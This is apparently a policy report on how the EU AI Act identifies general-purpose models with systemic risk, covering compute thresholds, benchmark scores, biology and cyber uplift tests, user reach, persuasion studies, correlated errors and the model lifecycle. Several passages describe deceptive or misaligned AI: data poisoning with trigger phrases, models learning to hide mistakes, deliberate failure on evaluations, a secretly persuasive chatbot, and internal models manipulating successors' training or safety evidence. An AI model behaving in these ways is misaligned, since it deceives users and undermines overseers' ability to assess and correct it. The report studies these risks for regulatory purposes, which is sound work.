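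Many of these figures are rough. When a developer doesn't publish enough information, Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. A regulator that has to rely on outside estimates could easily misclassify a model in the same way.

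Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help only for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 estimate ranges from 10 to 80 models, depending on how much companies invest and how many of them compete at the frontier. In all the scenarios, a fixed threshold covers more and more models.

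The Commission must update the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. Its consolidated text of Article 51, dated 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission was planning to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but by April the Commission hadn't committed to changing it.

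Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models a regulator wants to cover. As training becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to reach any given level of ability, so the threshold should fall if the aim is to cover every model above that level. It should rise if the aim is to cover only the leading models, because their developers keep using more compute. Erben and colleagues prefer to cover only the leading models. They recommend a threshold of 10^26 for now, reviewed twice a year, so that the AI Office can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

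Their choice fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is relative to the most advanced models. It fits the argument about danger less well, because a 2024 model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models come out, unless defences have improved. The change would also have a large practical effect. Among the models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. The presumption would no longer cover GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

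Providers can also contest the presumption. If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the additional duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so objecting doesn't delay them. However, the Commission needs a way to measure capability other than the threshold to decide such cases well.

### A proposal based on benchmarks

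Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggested one to the Joint Research Centre. They combine a model's results on several benchmarks into a single score and compare it with the score of a reference model. The full proposal has six benchmarks, and the worked example in the annex uses four:

- MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects;
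- GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour;
- the hardest level of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, which consists of short programming tasks.

The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test whether a model can work as an agent on software and machine-learning projects.

The weights come from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. It treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark, rescaled so that scores on every benchmark have the same spread. It then finds the line along which the points vary most. Since models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, this line runs roughly from weak models to strong ones, and a model's position along it can serve as a measure of general capability.

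Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models. The line accounted for 69% of the variation between them, and the four benchmarks had almost equal weight. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The reference model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Its results were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. Multiplying these by their published weights gives 1.91, 1.44, 1.09 and 1.79, which add up to 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98. The annex lists 0.993 because the published weights are rounded. Any model that scores at least as high as GPT-4o would count as having high-impact capabilities.

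Comparing these scores with the compute estimates shows how far the two measures can disagree:

| Model | Training compute according to Epoch AI | Benchmark score | At or above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 3.107 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.108 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | About 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.993 | Reference model |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.523 | No |
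| Claude 3 Opus | About 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.493 | No |

Llama 3.1 405B took almost five times as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B but scored less than half as high. o3-mini, a small reasoning model that was probably under the compute threshold, scored highest of all 33 models. On these figures, the compute presumption would have missed the strongest model in the sample and included two that didn't reach the benchmark standard.

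To avoid waste, the proposal tests models in tiers instead of running every benchmark on every model. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro drops out. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH, and only those that score at least 40% and 45% respectively go on to the expensive agent tests. These thresholds are illustrative. Llama 3.1 405B would have passed the first tier with 73%, but probably failed the second with 36% on GPQA-diamond.

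Hobbhahn and colleagues call the example a proof of concept, and parts of it are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models available at the time, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The 73% listed for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on the hardest mathematics problems is almost certainly an error, since GPT-4o scored 48%. The overall ranking is more stable than these cases suggest. Removing any one of the four benchmarks left it much the same, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. But a fault in the test setup can greatly change a single model's score, which matters to a provider whose model is close to the cut-off.

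A provider might also want its model to fail the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues think this is unlikely on the question-and-answer tests, because the procedure is fixed and a poor score would put customers off. They see more opportunity for deliberate failure on the agent tests, where the result depends on the software around the model. They suggest that if the regulator gets a much better result with the same methods, the regulator's result should prevail.

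Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Under the proposal, a benchmark is saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. HumanEval had plausibly reached that point by May 2025, before the proposal was published. The annex lists a score of 95% for o3-mini on the MATH problems, so they can't separate today's leading models very well either. On GPQA-diamond, Google reported 92% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Hobbhahn and colleagues expected such problems and recommended replacing benchmarks, and updating the reference model, every six months. The Commission would have to follow that schedule, but according to LexisNexis, the criteria for systemic risk were among the items it gave lower priority in 2026.

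### Whether models help novices in biology

A high score on biology questions doesn't show that a model would help a person carry out an attack. Researchers measure this help, known as uplift, by comparing a group given access to the model with a group that has only ordinary means, such as the internet.

In the most realistic laboratory test so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues at the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material. About four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the main workflow, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group, so the models made no detectable difference to the main outcome.

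The results for single tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. The group that used them did better on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

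Too few people in either group finished the workflow for the trial to detect a modest effect on completion, but the result is evidence against a large one. If mid-2025 models had turned most novices into competent virologists, far more than four people would have finished.

A study of computer-based work had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts on three of the four tests with expert results. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the most out of them.

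Both results can be true, because a model can explain a procedure but can't physically perform it. Together they support a narrower version of the argument, that models can make up for much of an attacker's missing knowledge but much less of his missing practical skill. However, the models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old, and the newest ones may perform differently. An attacker with some laboratory training might also benefit more than a novice, since he already has the skill that a model can't easily supply.

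### Official tests of cyber ability

In hacking, the model can do the practical work itself. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated company network it had built. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from finding a way in to reaching protected data. Each model could use up to 10 million tokens. GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest, completed 9.8.

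Increasing the token budget to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. An attacker would need more money for this, but no extra skill. The larger budget also makes the model more dangerous without any change in its training compute.

In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this doesn't show that the model could successfully attack a well-defended company. Models did much worse in a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. The best ones in the earlier study completed fewer than two of its seven steps on average.

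The evidence that capability raises risk is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because successive models improved on the same test under the same conditions, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents intruded on real networks in 2026. The tests measure what an attacker could attempt, but the damage also depends on how well others defend themselves.

### Capability and behaviour

Capability mainly limits how much harm a model can do, while the model's propensities and safeguards affect how often it does any. Models of similar ability can therefore carry different levels of risk. A very capable model that misbehaves in one run out of a hundred could still do more damage than a weak one that misbehaves constantly.

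A model's limited ability can also hide poor safeguards. If that limit is the main thing keeping the risk low, the risk will rise as models improve unless something else replaces it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider can't avoid classification by pointing to safeguards it has built or plans to build. The Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks. Its provider must keep assessing and reducing them, and the safeguards count towards that duty.

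Vanschoren proposed using safety benchmarks alongside capability benchmarks to decide which models carry systemic risk, so that the classification also takes behaviour into account. To save money, the more expensive safety tests would apply only to models that are capable enough or that a company intends to use in a high-risk field.

The main obstacle is that the safety tests are uneven. Tests for cyberattacks were fairly mature in 2025, but tests for harmful manipulation were at an early stage, even though the Code requires its signatories to assess both. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and notes that many tests cover only a narrow aspect of safety. Many also contain model-written questions, which can be unreliable.

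Even a good set of fixed questions may miss harms that nobody foresaw, and a skilled attacker may get around whatever it covers. Vanschoren therefore also wants human experts to try to provoke harmful behaviour, and monitoring to continue once a model is on the market.

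## Why wider use is said to raise risk

The argument that systemic risk also increases with reach is simple: a flaw does more damage when more people depend on the thing that has it. But "reach" can mean at least four things:

- how many people use a model directly, for instance by typing questions into a chatbot;
- how many people see its output, perhaps by reading an article without knowing that a model wrote it;
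- how many businesses build products on it;
- how many critical institutions, such as hospitals and banks, depend on it.

A model can have a lot of one kind of reach and little of another. A homework chatbot may have 20 million users even though no hospital relies on it. A model that summarises patient records may have a few thousand users, all doctors and nurses, and affect the treatment of every patient in a country.

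### What EU law counts

The AI Act counts both registered end users and registered business users, but sets a threshold only for business users (10,000 in the EU). Passing it meets only one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII, so it doesn't automatically classify a model as having systemic risk. The threshold is also crude, because a bakery that signs up and never uses the model would seem to count as much as a bank that runs its call centres on it.

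The Digital Services Act sets a much higher threshold and gives it more weight. Article 33 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Hacker and colleagues explain that providers of these services must deal with risks in four areas: illegal content, fundamental rights, public debate and elections, and the well-being of minors and the public.

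On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. It had reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for designation. But the Commission designated it as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this figure counts users of its search function, which is only part of what people use ChatGPT for. The new duties, such as risk assessments and independent audits, likewise apply to the search function. OpenAI has four months to comply, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

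Worldwide figures are much larger. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. According to PPC Land, Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Weekly and monthly counts can't be compared directly. These counts are also for products, which may run on several models, so they don't show how many people use any one model.

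### Small biases and large audiences

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, sets out the case for regulating reach. It considers only risks that would disappear if few people used the model. Most of these come from bias, defined as a tendency to select or frame information in a certain way. One slanted answer has little effect on one person, but months of slanted answers may gradually change what that person believes. Across millions of users, those changes can add up to a shift in public opinion.

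The examples given are fairly ordinary. A model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, use gender stereotypes in stories, treat American customs as the norm, or give misleading answers about climate change.

These effects add up because a model's slant pushes all its users in the same direction. When people instead read a hundred newspapers with different slants, some drift left and others right, and the average may hardly move. If a model with 100 million users changed the mind of one user in a thousand, that would be 100,000 people, although hardly anyone would notice a problem in a single conversation.

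Any reasonably capable language model can be biased, even if it is not a frontier model, and the harm comes from normal use, without an attacker. This makes the argument hard to fit into the Act's definition of systemic risk, but Röttger and colleagues rely on Recital 111 and Annex XIII to argue that the Commission can still take reach into account. They also found that reach had no prominent role in the third draft of the Code of Practice. Most of the duties in that draft, such as documenting risk assessments, were general enough to apply to bias as well.

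They concede that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so the risks it creates are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities. But they think these risks are "almost certainly materialising right now". They infer this from how widely people already use the models, and don't measure any change in public opinion.

The concession also depends on the definition of reach, which counts only people who interact directly with a model and excludes its use in healthcare, infrastructure and finance. A widely used model could do the most sudden damage in those sectors, so the concession doesn't apply to a model that fails in every hospital at once.

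### Counting the users of a model

Röttger and colleagues leave out people who only see a model's output because almost every internet user would qualify, and the count would no longer distinguish one model from another. For direct users, they propose that any organisation offering models to many people should report up to three monthly figures for each model:

- the registered users who sent it more than N requests through an app or website;
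- the unique IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) that did the same without registration;
- the users who sent it more than N requests through a programming interface, or API, which lets other software use the model.

They do not specify a value for N. It should be higher than one, so that a single try doesn't count, but low enough to include casual users. A regulator would then add up the figures from all the organisations that offer the same model.

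API figures alone would be much too low, because one API user may be a company with a million customers. Under the proposal, that company would also report how many people use its app. Suppose a developer's own app has 3 million registered users and 500,000 unregistered addresses, and its API has 2,000 customers, including a travel company whose app has 1 million users. The total is 4,502,000.

Some of these users appear twice. The travel company counts as an API user in addition to its customers, but this adds only one to the total. A programmer who uses both the developer's app and the API also counts twice. The larger error comes from people who use the same model through different companies. If 200,000 of the travel company's customers also use the developer's app, the true total is about 4.3 million, and the count is almost 5% too high. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to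 be negligible. That seems reasonable for a threshold in the millions, unless many people use the model both at work and at home.

Public figures such as downloads would be easier to collect, but they measure popularity. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. A download total also doesn't show how many people in the EU used the model last month, and it doesn't fall when people stop using the model. Closed models may have no downloads at all.

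Surveys have a different problem. Most people who use ChatGPT don't know which version of which model answers them. A regulator would also have to survey large, representative samples across the EU every month or so, which would be expensive.

Röttger and colleagues expect that organisations would have to report once they had thousands of users, and that reach would matter for systemic risk once a model had millions. They can't be more exact because little usage data is public, and they leave open whether the AI Act allows a regulator to demand the reports. If a company spreads its users over four versions of a model with the same bias, counting each version separately could also understate how many people the bias affects.

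### Experiments on political persuasion

Bias can only shift public opinion in this way if conversations with models change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*, reports the largest experiment on this. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

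The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points in the average condition. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

Model size made a fairly small difference to persuasiveness. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a second model choose the most persuasive of the draft replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o version. The result supports the claim that such risks can arise without a frontier model.

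Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Giving more facts worked better, but in the most persuasive conditions about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates. More than 2,300 Americans took part, and the researchers ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade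 them, so it is unclear whether the same would happen in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The advantage therefore seems to come from volume, which matters even more across a population because a model can talk to millions of people rather than one at a time.

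All of these experiments guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that guarantee. They built their own chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters, who had already used it for four weeks, to different versions for another eight. One version secretly argued against the user's opinion on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. A second group used a normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

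Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a range from −1.6 to 3.7, so the effect of secret persuasion on votes could be zero.

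The secret persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to use it. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to steer users towards economic topics. People who got more of these messages weren't more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a long argument.

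Politics is also a small part of ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with its model Claude were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Even at that rate, 100 million conversations would include 10,000 requests for voting advice.

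This is the best evidence so far on political persuasion in everyday use, and it suggests that a count of users greatly overstates a chatbot's political influence. How often users have relevant conversations would be a better guide, but Röttger and colleagues assume that a regulator can't know anything about what people discuss. But the experiment covered only one issue, the chatbot had instructions to be subtle, and the researchers hadn't trained the models to persuade. A gender or cultural bias could appear in far more conversations than an argument about basic income, so most of the examples in the Joint Research Centre study remain untested.

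### When a thousand hospitals share a model

Reach can also make many institutions fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different model, and each model has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. About 10 hospitals will have a failure in an average year. If all 1,000 use one model with the same 1% chance of failing, there will usually be no failures, but each year there is a 1% chance that every hospital has one at once.

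| | 1,000 unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no hospital fails | About 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that every hospital fails | Practically zero | 1% |

The averages are equal, but the harm isn't, because hospitals can help each other. Suppose the others can take in the patients of up to 50 failed hospitals. With unrelated models, more than 50 would almost never fail in a year, so nearly all patients would find a bed. With a shared model, a failure would leave the patients of 950 hospitals with nowhere to go. Since that failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, the average is 9.5 such hospitals a year.

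Using two models instead of one helps only if their failures are unrelated. When both have the same chance *p* of failing, the chance that they fail together is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

where ρ, the correlation, is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With *p* at 1% and no correlation, both models fail together once in 10,000 years. With a correlation of 0.3, they do so about once in 330 years, or some 30 times as often. A country that has split its hospitals between two suppliers may therefore be much less safe than it looks.

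### Whether different models make different mistakes

A second model gives less protection the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, the market could become less diverse as models improve.

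Later studies found similar patterns in other kinds of work:

- In forecasting, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.
- On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, which was worse than the best single model at 91%.
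- When nine models judged the same items, all nine were wrong on 51 of them, about 5%. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened less than once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that the panel had only as much independent information as two judges.

Comparing models in pairs can underestimate the chance that all of them fail. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.1% to 2.3% that he had predicted from the correlations between pairs. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true share could be from 3% to 8%.

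Choosing models from different developers may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how often two models both accept the same false statement. With one method, which reads a model's judgement from its internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method that share rose slightly. Each model's error rate mattered at least as much as how different the two models were. A hospital might therefore gain more from a more accurate second model than from one made by a different developer.

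Part of the overlap probably comes from the tests. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that would also fool many people, and if the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong. A second supplier protects a hospital better against breakdowns than against errors of judgement, because a faulty update or a power cut at one company won't normally affect the other, but models from both companies may misread the same medical record.

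Kim and colleagues also simulated what shared errors could mean for job applicants. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of the difference is harmless, because all the employers had the same job description and the models may have correctly rated the same people as unsuitable. Kim and colleagues also mention earlier theoretical work in which applicants benefit on average when employers use the same model, since about as many people get hired and those with offers have more choice, but this does not help someone whom every employer rejects by mistake.

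A regulator who counts the users of only one model can underestimate how many people a weakness affects, because other models may share it. If ten models with 5 million users each have the same weakness, it affects 50 million people, even though the market looks diverse.

### Finding and fixing faults in widely used models

Wide use can also make a model safer. A fault that appears once in a million conversations would take nearly three years, on average, to appear in a model that has 1,000 conversations a day. In a model that has 100 million a day, it would appear about 100 times on the first day. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can then correct the fault for everyone at once. A thousand hospitals that each used a different model would have to find and fix their faults separately, and many wouldn't have the staff to do it.

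If this made the shared hospital model ten times as reliable, its chance of failing would fall from 1% to 0.1% a year, and the average number of hospital failures from 10 to 1. But the worst case would still be 1,000 failures, and the average number of hospitals whose patients no other hospital could take would be 0.95, compared with almost none if the hospitals used unrelated models. Whether the shared model is better depends on how much worse it is for all hospitals to fail together than for a few to fail every year.

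Wide use is best at exposing obvious faults. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed. A slight slant is harder to notice. In their own experiment, users of the secretly persuasive chatbot were somewhat more likely than users of the normal version to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and somewhat less willing to recommend it. But they trusted it about as much, and the researchers found no clear drop in how much they used it.

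Audits could find secret persuasion that individual users miss. The persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can regularly ask it the same questions and look for changes. This is easier for a widely used model, because more people have a reason to check it. Audits work less well if the bias was there from the start, because there is no unbiased version to compare it with.

A provider that can send a repair to every hospital can also send every hospital a faulty update. Providers can reduce this danger by giving an update to a small share of users first. They can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and no single company can correct a mistake shared by many companies' models. If a company has biased its chatbot on purpose, only that company can correct it centrally, and users would have to rely on outside pressure or switch to another product.

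## When in a model's life the risk arises

A provider can fix a model for all its users at once only while it controls every copy. Before release, the provider has more options, such as changing the training or not releasing the model. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act says that systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's lifecycle, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research and development before putting them on the market. This exclusion matters most for models that AI companies use to build other models.

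### From training data to withdrawal

A developer begins by choosing training data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents on the web that teach a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. If the developer finds the documents at this stage, it can simply delete them. In the Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues suggest reviewing training data for signs of poisoning or tampering.

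During the main training run, the model gains most of its general abilities, possibly including some the developer doesn't want, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The developer can pause the run and test the partly trained model. The developer also has to guard the parameters, because anyone who steals them gets the results of the training at almost no cost.

Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it can also teach bad habits. If graders reward answers that merely look correct, the model may learn to hide its mistakes. The developer can train this out if its tests reveal it, and outside evaluators may find what its staff missed. Testing itself can also go wrong, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026.

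Many developers then use the model in their own work. An error in code it writes could end up in its successor, and only the developer's staff can catch the error, because outsiders may not know the model exists.

Once the model is on the market, criminals can use it too. The provider can block their accounts, customers can limit what the model may do in their products, and the Commission can restrict access. Other companies may train the model further and accidentally weaken its safeguards. A provider that hosts the model can refuse to run the changed version, but if the model has been downloaded, the provider has to rely on whoever changed it to act.

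Even withdrawing a model carries a risk. If a provider switches off an old model that a hospital uses to summarise patient records, the hospital may have to move to a new one before its staff have tested it. Long notice from the provider and a fallback at the hospital can reduce this risk.

### How EU law treats the time before release

Article 52 suggests that a provider's duties can begin before a model's release. A provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will pass the compute threshold, and it usually knows this before training ends. If the exclusion for research and development applied to every model until its release, a provider would have no duties during training, and by the time its duties began, it would be too late to choose different data.

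For models intended for the market, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the lifecycle as beginning with the "large pre-training run", the main run that builds a model's general capabilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. Providers should estimate the compute before the run starts to find out whether they have to notify the Commission, and they must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the lifecycle. Under this definition, however, the lifecycle begins after the developer has chosen most of its data, and poisoned documents are easiest to remove during that selection.

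The Code also covers the time before release. Signatories must write a safety framework that takes into account the models they are developing and using as well as those they sell. For risks they divide into tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any they have now. The lighter tests during development can be automated, and signatories choose and justify the points that trigger them. The full assessment must take place before release. A company could therefore use a new model internally for months with only the lighter tests, unless those tests or an incident gave it reason to do more.

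Neither document settles what happens if a developer never plans to sell a model. The Act defines a provider as a body that develops a model or has one developed, and places it on the market. Under Recital 97, internal use counts as placing a model on the market only if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights.

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its next model, which it will sell. A regulator could argue that the unreleased model is essential for the product. The company could reply that the model is essential only for developing a future product, and that the definition excludes research and development. The Commission lists essential internal processes as an example but doesn't explain what "essential" means, so either side could be right.

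### Models that help build their successors

A model with no outside users has no reach, but it can still increase systemic risk. If it speeds up research, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner and defenders have less time to prepare. It could also pass on its own flaws to later models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, includes the danger that models used extensively at AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors, or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people might be more likely to lose control over AI if systems could build their own successors without human help.

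The best evidence on the speed of model improvement is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

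METR measured this with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

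METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. But METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

Outsiders could easily have missed the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The faster trend becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. A regulator that waits for models to reach the market would therefore learn about the acceleration late.

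### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research. The company would meet it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

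On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement was about a single model.

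Expectations are worth counting because benchmark scores rise only after the research that improved the models, so a company that waits for them makes its safety decisions too late. Anthropic has acknowledged that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast that the company keeps secret. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers speed up.

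Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give 3 × 3 = 9 times as much "effective" compute. At double the rate, one year would bring two normal years of growth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. If training compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

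Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the calculation a step further. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was writing for herself. She assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

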